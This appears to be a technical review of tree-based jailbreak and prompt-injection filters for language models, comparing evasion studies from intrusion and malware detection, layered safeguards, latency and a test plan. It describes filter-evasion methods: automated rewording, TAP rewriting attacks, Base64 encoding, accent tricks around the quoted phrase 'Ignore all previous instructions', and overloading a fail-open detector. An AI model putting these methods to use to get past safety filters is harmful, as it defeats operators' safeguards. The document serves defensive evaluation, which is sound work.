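A defender also can't define the set as every text with the same meaning, because no program can reliably decide which texts belong to it. Using a language model to generate rephrasings doesn't solve this. Casadio and colleagues asked two people to check a sample of these rephrasings. The two judged that only 70 to 88 per cent should keep the original label, and they often disagreed about which ones. One rephrasing changed "How long will I be contagious?" to "How many years will I be contagious?"

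Even a perfect test of meaning would be too narrow, because an attacker can use any prompt that gets the harmful answer. To certify a filter against free rewriting, a defender would have to prove that the filter rejects the embedding of every such prompt. That depends on how the language model behind the filter responds to every possible text.

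## What happened when tree-based detectors were attacked

One study has attacked NVIDIA's jailbreak filter directly. In *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) found that automated rewording got past the filter in 65 per cent of cases on average. Rates for the five detectors tested ranged from 13 per cent to NVIDIA's 65 per cent.

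The test used only 78 jailbreaks, so the true evasion rate for similar jailbreaks could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 75 per cent for NVIDIA's filter, and from 7 to 22 per cent for the most resistant detector. Because these ranges don't overlap, the gap is too large to be chance.

NVIDIA's filter also missed 13 per cent of the jailbreaks before anyone reworded them. The 65 per cent appears to include these, because the figure covers every altered prompt that the detector passed. Of the jailbreaks the filter had originally caught, about 60 per cent got through after rewording. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield missed a similar share of the original prompts, 10 per cent, but rewording raised this only to 13 per cent.

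It is much less clear that the trees are to blame. At least three of the other four detectors are fully fine-tuned neural networks, while NVIDIA left its encoder unchanged. Hackett and colleagues compared finished products, which also differed in their training prompts, so the weakness could lie in the encoder, the training data, the forest or some combination. A researcher could isolate the forest's effect by replacing it with logistic regression while keeping the same encoder and training prompts.

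The true figure could be higher or lower because of other features of the test. The attacker could see every detector's scores except Microsoft's, whereas a deployed filter might hide them. But an attacker who also analysed NVIDIA's public trees might do better. Some altered prompts may have passed the filter but no longer worked as jailbreaks. Hackett and colleagues did some checks for this but say it needs more rigorous measurement. Four of the five authors work for Mindgard, a security vendor with a commercial interest in showing that filters are weak.

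### Intrusion detectors that held up

Zaro obtained nearly the opposite result with detectors of network attacks. These detectors classify flows, which are records of individual connections between two computers. A flow's features include the number and size of the data packets each side sent and how long the connection lasted.

Zaro trained a random forest of 100 trees and an XGBoost model (boosted trees) of 300 trees, each up to eight tests deep. For comparison, he also trained two small neural networks, a convolutional network and a transformer. The data came from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of network traffic, and each flow had 82 features. Zaro set each detector's threshold to flag about 1 per cent of harmless flows. At those thresholds, all four detected at least 99.9 per cent of unaltered attacks. These detection rates are a best case because similar flows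 from the same attack session could be in both the training and test data.

The attacker could change 42 of the 82 features. Under Zaro's rule, attackers control what their own computer sends and when, but not how the victim's computer replies. The 42 therefore include the number, size and timing of outgoing packets, the length of the connection and the pauses in it. They also include some totals that depend partly on the victim's replies. The other 40, which stayed fixed, included the statistics on the replies, the protocol and the counts of TCP flags (markers that computers use to open, manage and close a connection).

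Zaro limited the L-infinity size of the change on a logarithmic scale, so each limit roughly caps the factor by which a feature can be multiplied or divided. At a limit of 0.2, that factor was 1.9 for a typical feature, so a value of 1,000 could become anything from about 530 to 1,900. At 0.5, the typical factor was 5. Zaro treats changes up to 0.2 as plausible for a real attacker and included 0.5 as a stress test. Whole numbers had to stay whole, and a feature's minimum, mean and maximum had to stay in order.

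To rule out a weak attack as the explanation for the results, Zaro ran the exact MILP search of Kantchelian and colleagues on both tree ensembles. The search certifies a detection if no permitted change brings the flow's score below the threshold. There is no comparable exact result for the neural networks, so the table shows how many attack flows they still detected after a query attack with access to their scores.

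| Limit | Forest, certified | XGBoost, certified | Convolutional network, query attack | Transformer, query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | at least 99.8% | at least 100.0% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | at least 98.8% | at least 99.3% | 18.7% | 66.7% |

In roughly 20,000 searches, the solver found 55 evading flows and left 49 cases undecided. The convolutional network's 18.7 per cent is an average over five training runs, which ranged from 7 to 32 per cent. Random changes of the same size left its detection rate at 97 per cent, so the damage depended on the direction of the changes, not only their size. The query attack may have missed some evading flows, in which case the neural networks are weaker than they appear in the table.

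At a limit of 0.2, a simpler search that tries values on either side of each threshold reduced XGBoost's detection rate to 99.7 per cent, although the exact search certified 100.0 per cent. These results are inconsistent, because an exact search would find any evading flow that a simpler one finds under the same rules. The two searches probably differed slightly in which flows they counted or which changes they allowed. The discrepancy is too small to affect the main result.

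Zaro had not expected the trees to do so well. He suggests that many of their tests use features the attacker can't change, but he did not check this. For example, suppose a forest flags a flow when at least 30 of its 100 trees vote "attack", and 40 trees reach that vote using only the fixed features. The attacker then can't evade the forest by changing the other 42 features.

The fixed features can't fully explain the trees' robustness, because the neural networks had the same fixed features and still failed at the larger limit. The networks may have relied less on those features, or small changes to many of the other features may have added up. Repeating the exact search with all 82 features free to change would show how much of the trees' robustness depends on the fixed ones.

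### Attacks unlike those in training

Zaro's second experiment was less favourable to the trees. He removed one family of attacks from the training data, retrained the detectors and tested them on the missing family. Nobody altered these flows to evade detection.

| Family left out of training | Forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
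| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scanning | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| **Average** | **76.2%** | **40.2%** | **25.8%** | **22.8%** |

The two tree ensembles were almost equally robust to altered versions of known attacks, but XGBoost detected only about half as many unfamiliar attacks as the forest. A robustness score would not have revealed this difference, because an altered flow stays close to an attack the detector has already seen, while a new kind of attack may have quite different features.

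Detection rates varied a lot around the averages. The forest detected more than 80 per cent of port scans in two training runs and about a quarter in the other three. The botnet and web-attack figures are also unreliable, because each run tested only 221 botnet flows and 32 web-attack flows.

The threshold explains part of the failure. XGBoost usually scored unfamiliar port scans as more suspicious than harmless flows (AUC 0.949), but it detected only a tenth of them because most scored below the most suspicious 1 per cent of harmless traffic. An operator could catch more scans by lowering the threshold, but would also get more false alarms.

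Zaro tried several variations, and none closed the gap. Training on earlier traffic and testing on later traffic reduced the average for unfamiliar families to 69.6 per cent for the forest and 37.2 per cent for XGBoost. Training the trees to name the attack family, instead of only separating attacks from harmless traffic, raised XGBoost's average to 52.7 per cent but lowered the forest's to 67.0 per cent. Two detectors trained only on harmless traffic did worst, at 10.5 and 4.6 per cent. On a second dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the forest averaged 83.3 per cent and XGBoost 71.0 per cent, still well below their robustness to altered attacks.

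NVIDIA's filter shows a similar pattern on unaltered prompts. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on three public collections. The filter blocked 96.4 per cent of the 1,405 jailbreaks gathered by Shen and colleagues, most of which had been in its training data, and 85.6 per cent of the 520 AdvBench prompts, which NVIDIA's model card also lists as training data. But it blocked only 21.3 per cent of prompt injections, a kind of attack it was not built to detect. An attacker may therefore evade the filter more easily with an unfamiliar kind of prompt than by carefully rewording a familiar one.

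### When the attacker can change every feature

Other intrusion detectors have done far worse than Zaro's. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) let the attacker change every feature independently by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They tested forests and XGBoost models on one dataset of web addresses and three of network traffic. Their strongest attack was a random search that used the model's scores and made 150 queries per input. The table gives each model's accuracy without an attack, then its accuracy under attack, averaged over limits on feature changes from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations.

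| Data | Forest, unaltered | Forest, attacked | XGBoost, unaltered | XGBoost, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 97.7% | 79.3% | 98.1% | 36.2% |
| Traffic: UNSW-NB15 | 96.4% | 18.4% | 97.4% | 29.9% |
| Traffic: NF-ToN-IoT | 99.8% | 48.2% | 99.8% | 46.0% |
| Traffic: HIKARI-2021 | 99.8% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 43.8% |

These figures count both malicious traffic that the model missed and harmless traffic that the attack caused it to flag. On UNSW-NB15, the forest's accuracy fell almost to zero at limits above 0.167, so nearly every malicious flow must have evaded it. On NF-ToN-IoT, accuracy under attack settled near one half, which could mean either that most malicious flows passed or that most of the errors were false alarms.

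The attacker in this study also had more freedom than a real one. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge that their altered records may describe traffic that no real connection could produce. For example, packet count and byte count depend on each other, but the attack could change them separately. It could even change the number that stands for the protocol.

The scale used to measure changes also matters. Suppose most flows carry a few hundred bytes, but a few large downloads raise the standard deviation to 100,000. A limit of 0.3 standard deviations then allows a change of 30,000 bytes, which could multiply an ordinary flow's size by a hundred or make it negative. Zaro's logarithmic scale rules out such changes. The two studies also used different data and scoring methods, so the fixed features may not account for all of the difference.

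Rajhans and Khawarev also show that testing with the wrong attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. One of the other attacks they ran, ZOO, relies on estimated gradients, which are of little use against trees. Against XGBoost on the phishing data, it left average accuracy at 98.0 per cent, almost the same as without an attack, while the random search reduced it to 36.2 per cent. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference.

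Adding attacked examples to the training data helped in some cases. On the phishing data, it raised XGBoost's average accuracy under the random search from 37.2 to 75.5 per cent and lowered its ordinary accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. The forest on UNSW-NB15 improved from 18.4 to 34.0 per cent, which is still poor, and the forest on the phishing data became slightly less robust.

### Malware detectors

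Malware detection is closer to prompt filtering, because the attacker submits a whole file, which the defender converts into features. The attacker can make large changes to the file as long as the program still works.

EMBER, a boosted-tree classifier trained on 2018 data, is a common benchmark in this field. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) altered malware from two collections with several automated tools and kept the best result for each file. After alteration, EMBER missed 18,441 of the 18,750 files it had originally flagged in one collection (98.4 per cent) and 23,239 of 25,204 in the other (92.2 per cent).

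These rates are less alarming than they look, partly because Košťál and Jureček did not check that the altered files still ran. They relied on tools that are designed to preserve a program's function but sometimes produce broken files. EMBER was also a weak detector of this malware. At its strict threshold, meant to keep false positives below 0.1 per cent, it flagged only 42.1 per cent of the first collection before any alteration.

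A newer boosted-tree classifier, EMBER2024, flagged 97.6 per cent of the same collection. Košťál and Jureček found that it appeared more robust, with a relatively low success rate for attacks aimed at it. Both classifiers use the same boosting library, LightGBM, so boosted trees alone can't explain the difference. The newer model has more recent training data and additional features, including details of a file's digital signature and warnings about malformed files.

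The newer classifier still has trouble with malware that has evaded other defences. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, report that it detects 94.5 per cent of ordinary malware at a false positive rate of 1 per cent. They also collected 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products had all missed at first. In a test using these files, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.954, and its area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.997 to 0.572. The second drop was larger partly because malicious files made up only 2 per cent of the harder test, compared with half of the ordinary one.

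These files suggest that malware that gets past one kind of detector is also harder for another kind to catch, but they were not adaptive attacks on EMBER2024. Their makers may have designed some to evade antivirus products, while others may have been new.

### What the attacker controls

These cases differ in their data, attacks and thresholds, so comparing their results can't show which difference matters most. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained the same kinds of classifier on two sets of features from the same files. One was EMBER's standard set of several thousand features. The other had 40 features, chosen because attackers without the program's source code would find them hard to change in a way that helps them.

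They then attacked 200 malware files that each detector had caught. The table shows the share of these files that each detector still caught under all eight attacks, with its AUC on unaltered files in brackets.

| Classifier | Standard features | 40 chosen features |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 75.0% (0.975) | 99.0% (0.923) |
| Random forest | 81.0% (0.962) | 98.5% (0.946) |
| Neural network | 82.0% (0.916) | 100% (0.899) |
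| Nearest neighbours | 0% (0.886) | 93.5% (0.837) |

Ease of evasion depended much more on the features than on whether the detector used trees or a neural network. With the standard features, boosted trees were somewhat easier to evade than the neural network, the reverse of Zaro's result. With the chosen features, all three detectors were very hard to evade but less accurate on unaltered files, especially the boosted trees. Each attack had only 60 seconds per file, so an attacker with more time might have evaded more of the detectors.

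Attackers can easily increase some of the 40 features but not reduce them. For instance, they can add sections to a program, but removing sections without breaking it is hard. Gimenez and colleagues use this to design a detector with a certificate that holds however large the change is. If attackers can only raise the features, and the detector's score never falls when a feature rises, then no attack can lower the score. Boosted trees trained on the 40 features under this rule resisted every attack, but their AUC fell to 0.762. With the standard features, many of which an attacker can lower, trees trained under the same rule withstood only 73.5 per cent of attacks.

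Choosing features based on examples of attacks worked better than choosing them by hand. Gimenez and colleagues collected 1,033 altered files and kept only the features whose values never fell when a file was altered. A random forest trained on those features resisted every attack in the test and had an AUC of 0.952, only 0.010 below that of the forest trained on all the features. But the examples and the test attacks came from the same software package, so a new method of altering files might still succeed.

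The studies line up fairly well when sorted by how much of the input the attacker controls:

| Detector | Features the attacker can change | Limit on the change | Result for trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zaro's intrusion detectors | 42 of 82 | A factor of about 2 for a typical feature | Almost no evasion |
| Malware, 40 chosen features | Few in a useful direction | The program must still work | 1 to 1.5% evaded |
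| Malware, standard features | Almost all, at least partly | The program must still work | 19 to 25% evaded; over 90% for EMBER |
| Rajhans and Khawarev's intrusion detectors | All, independently | 0.3 standard deviations | Average accuracy of 18 to 49% |
| NVIDIA's jailbreak filter | All, through the wording | The prompt must still work | 65% passed |

The order is suggestive but rests on only a few studies. It also helps make sense of conflicting results elsewhere. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) notes that earlier intrusion-detection studies disagree about whether ensembles resist evasion better than single models, and attributes this to differences in the models, attacks and test methods. Studies that let attackers change different features could easily reach opposite conclusions about the same kind of tree.

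By this measure, a filter that sees only an embedding is poorly protected. The attacker writes the entire prompt, and every number in the embedding depends on it. Zaro's data included the victim's replies, which the attacker could not change, but an embedding has no equivalent. The rule that attackers can only raise a feature doesn't apply either, since rewording the prompt can move any number up or down. The attacker's main handicap is still that no rewording changes only one number.

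Some of an embedding's numbers may still be more stable than others. To find them, a developer could borrow the method of Gimenez and colleagues by embedding many jailbreaks alongside rewordings that still work, then looking for numbers that barely change between versions. A forest trained only on those numbers might be harder to evade, but it would be useful only if they also separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. There is no particular reason to expect that from how the encoder is trained.

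## Using a tree-based filter in front of a language model

A filter that a determined attacker can evade may still be worth running, because many people who try a jailbreak copy one from a forum. A tree ensemble trained on those prompts can block most of them with little compute. When a new jailbreak starts to circulate, the operator can add it to the training data and retrain the trees without changing the encoder. The operator can also audit the trees' decision exactly, by listing every test behind a verdict and often by computing the smallest change to the embedding that would reverse it. But the tests don't explain the verdict in ordinary terms, because the embedding's numbers have no plain meaning.

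### Cost and latency

The trees require almost no arithmetic compared with the encoder. A forest of 100 trees, each up to 20 tests deep, makes at most 2,000 comparisons per prompt. The encoder in *Reflex-Guard* is small, with 33 million parameters, but performs roughly 20 million multiplications per token.

The boosted trees in *Reflex-Guard* took far less time than the encoder, but a random forest of 500 trees added 132 milliseconds, nearly four times the encoder's 35. The comparisons in the trees should take a few milliseconds at most, so the rest is probably software overhead from running each tree separately. If that overhead grows in proportion to the number of trees, a forest of 100 would add about 26 milliseconds. An operator should time the actual software, and could probably speed up a slow forest by converting it to compiled code.

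According to NVIDIA's *Support Matrix*, its container can run the encoder on a graphics processor (GPU) or an ordinary processor (CPU), but runs the forest only on a CPU. NVIDIA's guide to jailbreak protection lists latencies for the perplexity rules but not for the forest. The table below compares latencies for those rules, the *Reflex-Guard* filters and two neural detectors. Red Hat timed the smaller neural detector on a laptop, and the time for the larger one comes from NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard Multilingual 8B V1 NIM Performance*. Because the hardware differs, only large differences in latency are informative.

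| Detector | Hardware | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Small encoder with boosted trees | Modest GPU for the encoder | 38 ms |
| Small encoder with 500-tree forest | Modest GPU for the encoder | 167 ms |
| Fine-tuned neural classifier, 200 million parameters | Laptop | About 90 ms |
| Neural guard model, 8 billion parameters | Data-centre GPU, one user | 136 ms |
| NVIDIA's perplexity rules | GPU | 115 ms |
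| NVIDIA's perplexity rules | CPU | 2,057 ms |

The 8-billion-parameter model slows down under load, averaging 3.6 seconds per request with 100 simultaneous users. In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) estimated that boosted trees cost $2.77 per million requests, compared with $13.54 for a fine-tuned neural network with 2 billion parameters. Their trees used word frequencies, so a filter that also runs an encoder would cost more.

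Retraining is also quick. In *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (2026), training trees on fixed text embeddings to recognise malicious database commands took 69 seconds for boosted trees (XGBoost) and 502 seconds for a random forest. An operator who stores the embeddings of old prompts needs to encode only the new ones before retraining. Labelling the new prompts and checking for false positives will probably take longer than the training.

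### What each defence buys

An operator can add several protections around a tree-based filter. Some reduce the number of inputs close to a harmful prompt that evade the filter, while others only make those inputs harder to find.

| Measure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Return no score | Slows the search |
| Limit queries | Slows the search |
| Watch accounts for repeated near-misses | Slows the search |
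| Keep the encoder and trees private | Slows the search |
| Clean up unusual characters before encoding | Reduces evasion by the tricks it covers |
| Retrain on caught attempts | Reduces evasion by similar prompts, with no guarantee for others |
| Robust training | Reduces evasion in tests on other data; untested on text embeddings |

An operator of NVIDIA's filter can log its score and show users only the verdict. This has no downside and withholds information that query attacks rely on, but anyone with a copy of the public model can compute the score themselves.

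Private weights and query limits may delay an attacker only briefly. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack called TAP, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a prompt to get a harmful answer from another. OpenAI's moderation filter, whose weights are private, protected the target. The standard attack succeeded in 28.4 per cent of cases. When it had to continue until the answer also passed the filter, it succeeded in 88.3 per cent, compared with 97.6 per cent when there was no filter. Successful attacks took an average of 2.5 rounds, up from 1.8. Each round can involve several prompts, but a limit of a thousand queries would hardly matter. A limit low enough to stop this attack would also affect ordinary users who rephrase a blocked question a few times.

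Monitoring accounts works better the longer an attacker keeps trying. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which looks for attempts to extract an application's hidden instructions over a series of queries. When it waited for at least 5 interactions before judging, it caught 45 per cent of attacks with a false positive rate of 4.0 per cent. With at least 15, it caught 72 per cent with a false positive rate of 1.9 per cent. The operator of an embedding filter already has the embeddings and scores that a similar monitor needs. A run of prompts with similar embeddings and scores near the threshold suggests that somebody is searching for a way past the filter. Such a monitor won't catch an attacker who succeeds within a few attempts, or one who prepares the attack on a private copy of the filter and sends a single prompt.

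Cleaning up the text before filtering it can block a whole class of evasions. In an example from Red Hat, a simple rule that blocked "Ignore all previous instructions" let the sentence through when one letter had an accent. In *Reflex-Guard*, the classifier caught 7 of 100 harmful prompts written in Base64, a code that represents data as letters and digits, and all 100 when the researchers decoded them first. The published rule for detecting Base64 matches any four letters in a row, which would include ordinary words, so the working code presumably does more. The operator should also send the cleaned text to the language model. Otherwise the filter and the model process different prompts, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

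Retraining on caught attempts helps against close variants of those prompts, but it can worsen thresholds elsewhere, as adversarial boosting did with the digit classifier. The operator can only add attempts that somebody noticed, so another detector or a human reviewer has to find the ones the filter missed. Robust training targets evasion more directly, but on embeddings it would probably increase false positives.

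### Layering filters

Suppose that two filters each miss 20 per cent of altered prompts, and a prompt reaches the language model only if both pass it. If their errors are independent, they miss 4 per cent together. If they miss the same prompts, they miss 20 per cent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. With miss rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between the misses,

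joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two filters each miss 20 per cent, their joint miss rate is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 12 per cent.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often real layers fail together. The inputs were actions proposed by AI agents, including 560 that a safe system should block. One layer was a set of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

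| Pair | Missed separately | Expected if independent | Missed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The two judges' errors have a correlation of about 0.43. If two filters each missed 20 per cent and their errors had that correlation, both would miss the same 11 per cent. The patterns' errors were much closer to independent of the judge's, although that result rests on only seven joint misses. On actions from an unfamiliar domain, the patterns alone missed 52.9 per cent.

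Yang also found that improving one layer doesn't necessarily improve the whole system. Adding patterns for cloud computing cut the pattern layer's misses by a fifth, but any three of the judges together already caught everything the new patterns caught. Retraining a tree-based filter could likewise improve the filter without improving the system, and an operator would notice this only by measuring the filters together.

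Nobody in Yang's study was trying to evade the layers. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards with the language model Vicuna-7B, using attacks designed around each defence. With no safeguards, a search that assembled fluent prompts from stock sentences succeeded in 74 per cent of attempts. None of the four pairs of safeguards they attacked let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone. Six safeguards together let through 57 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the best of the six alone. The researchers had expected 47 per cent from testing each one separately.

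The remaining safeguard, a neural guard model with 8 billion parameters, let through only 3 per cent by itself. Adding it to the other six reduced the total to 2 per cent, so nearly all the protection came from this one filter. But it let through 19 per cent when the attacker used a language model to rewrite prompts, even with a thirtieth of the search budget.

Two of the weaker safeguards resemble parts of NVIDIA's system. One blocked text to which a language model assigns low probability, much like the perplexity rules. It stopped every prompt with a garbled ending but none of the 100 fluent attacks. The other applied a linear classifier to Vicuna's internal activations, which is similar to classifying an embedding. It blocked 89 per cent of plainly worded harmful requests but none of the fluent attacks. On a more cautious language model, it blocked 49 per cent of the fluent attacks. A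 forest might do better than a linear classifier, but these results are not evidence that it would.

Evaluations with fixed attacks can make layering look better than it is. Xin and colleagues found that nearly every jailbreak method they tried was detectable by at least one of six filters. But PromptGuard, one of the filters that caught the most, also flagged every harmless prompt in their comparison. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten neural guard models on 1,445 prompts, and 291 of the prompts defeated at least seven models. If the models had erred independently at their measured rates, about 140 prompts would have defeated that many. The most accurate model scored 91.0 per cent on prompts from public collections and 33.8 per cent on 145 newly written ones.

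Two filters that work in different ways could have a combined miss rate fairly close to the example's 4 per cent when people reuse known jailbreaks. If an attacker adapts to the whole system, it is safer to assume a combined miss rate of 20 per cent, and even that requires each filter to miss only 20 per cent under such an attack.

Layers also add delay and false positives. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports a test in which the first layer added about half a second and raised the detection of policy violations from 75 to 83 per cent. Further layers raised detection to close to 99 per cent, probably in part because they checked for different violations. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven safeguards together refused 83 per cent of harmless prompts, although testing them separately had suggested 60 per cent. Alotaibi and Ahmed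 chose harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, so the rate for everyday prompts would be lower.

A tree-based filter can make a system less safe if the prompts it passes skip later checks. Majhi and colleagues tested a design in which boosted trees handled the prompts they classified with high confidence and sent only uncertain ones to a neural network. On attacks from unfamiliar sources, the trees passed 72 per cent with high confidence, so the neural network never checked them. By itself, the network caught 97.5 per cent of those attacks, though it also blocked about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts in the test. The trees used word frequencies, and embeddings might handle new wording better. But NVIDIA's forest missed four in five jailbreaks in ToxicChat, so a similar failure is plausible. It is safer to let the tree-based filter block prompts immediately but send everything it passes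 to the next check.

### When the detector is down

NVIDIA's jailbreak check lets requests through whenever the connection to the detector fails, times out or returns an error. The library logs the failure but returns no error to the application, so the check can stop working without anyone noticing. NVIDIA advises operators to monitor whether the detector is available and to combine it with checks that don't depend on an external service.

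Blocking every prompt during a filter outage is safer than letting prompts through, but it makes the whole application unavailable. Letting prompts through gives attackers a reason to overload the filter, since they don't need to evade it if they can make it time out.

A set of text patterns could serve as the local check. In Red Hat's examples, a check with a single pattern took about 6 milliseconds but was easy to evade. A much broader set still missed subtler attacks and blocked a harmless question about entering recovery mode on a laptop. A second copy of the jailbreak filter on the application's own server would protect better, and both the encoder and the forest can run on a CPU. To detect silent failures, an operator can send a known jailbreak through the live system every few minutes and raise an alarm if it isn't blocked.

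### A test plan

Testing should start with the trees. For a sample of harmful prompts that the filter blocks, the tester computes the exact evasion distance, or upper and lower bounds on it if the forest is too large for the solver. The tester then rewords the prompts, confirms that the new versions still get harmful answers, and measures how far their embeddings move. It is a warning sign if evading vectors lie much closer to the original embeddings than typical rewordings do, although this doesn't prove that any text would produce those vectors.

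The tester should repeat this with logistic regression trained on the same embeddings, to find out whether the trees add any robustness. If the logistic regression score is w · x + b, where w is the list of weights, x is the embedding and b is a constant, the exact L2 evasion distance is |w · x + b| divided by the Euclidean length of w. For the exact L-infinity distance, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

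The next test is how well the filter catches unfamiliar attacks. The tester retrains it with one family of jailbreaks left out at a time, as Zaro did with network attacks, and measures how many of the missing family it catches. The tester should set the threshold beforehand to give a chosen false positive rate on harmless prompts from the application itself, because thresholds transfer poorly between sources. Alotaibi and Ahmed set their activation classifier to block 1 per cent of general instructions, and it blocked at least 18 per cent of harmless prompts on sensitive topics. The sample of harmless prompts also has to be large enough to estimate the rate precisely. Ten false positives in 1,000 prompts are consistent with a true rate of about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent, while 100 in 10,000 narrow the range to 0.8 to 1.2 per cent.

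Almost any filter can look good if its threshold is chosen after seeing the attacks. *Reflex-Guard* caught none of 60 prompts from an attack called DrAttack at its normal threshold of 0.25, but reportedly caught all 60 at 0.03 without blocking any of 2,000 harmless prompts. The classifier's reported precision implies about 120 false positives at 0.25, and lowering the threshold can't reduce that number, so the claim of zero at 0.03 can't be right if both figures are for the same prompts.

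In the last test, testers should attack the complete system with access to the encoder, the trees, the threshold and details of every other layer. An attempt succeeds only if the prompt gets past all the filters and the language model gives a harmful answer. The testers should make the same attempts with the tree-based filter switched off and compare the success rates to measure what the filter contributes. They should also report success rates at several query budgets to show whether the filter resists evasion or only delays it.

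Testing a filter requires more than one attack method, because the strongest filter in Alotaibi and Ahmed's study let through 3 per cent under one method and 19 per cent under another. Each method also needs more than one run, because two runs of the same search can succeed on different requests. With 300 attempts and a true success rate of 20 per cent, the measured rate could easily be off by 4 or 5 percentage points. People should also check a sample of the answers, because the language model that graded them in that study gave different verdicts on 4.7 per cent of pairs when given the same input twice.

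Retraining moves the thresholds, so the operator needs to repeat the distance and held-out tests for every new forest. Both tests can run automatically. The attack by informed testers takes much more work, but it is worth repeating when the encoder or the other layers change.
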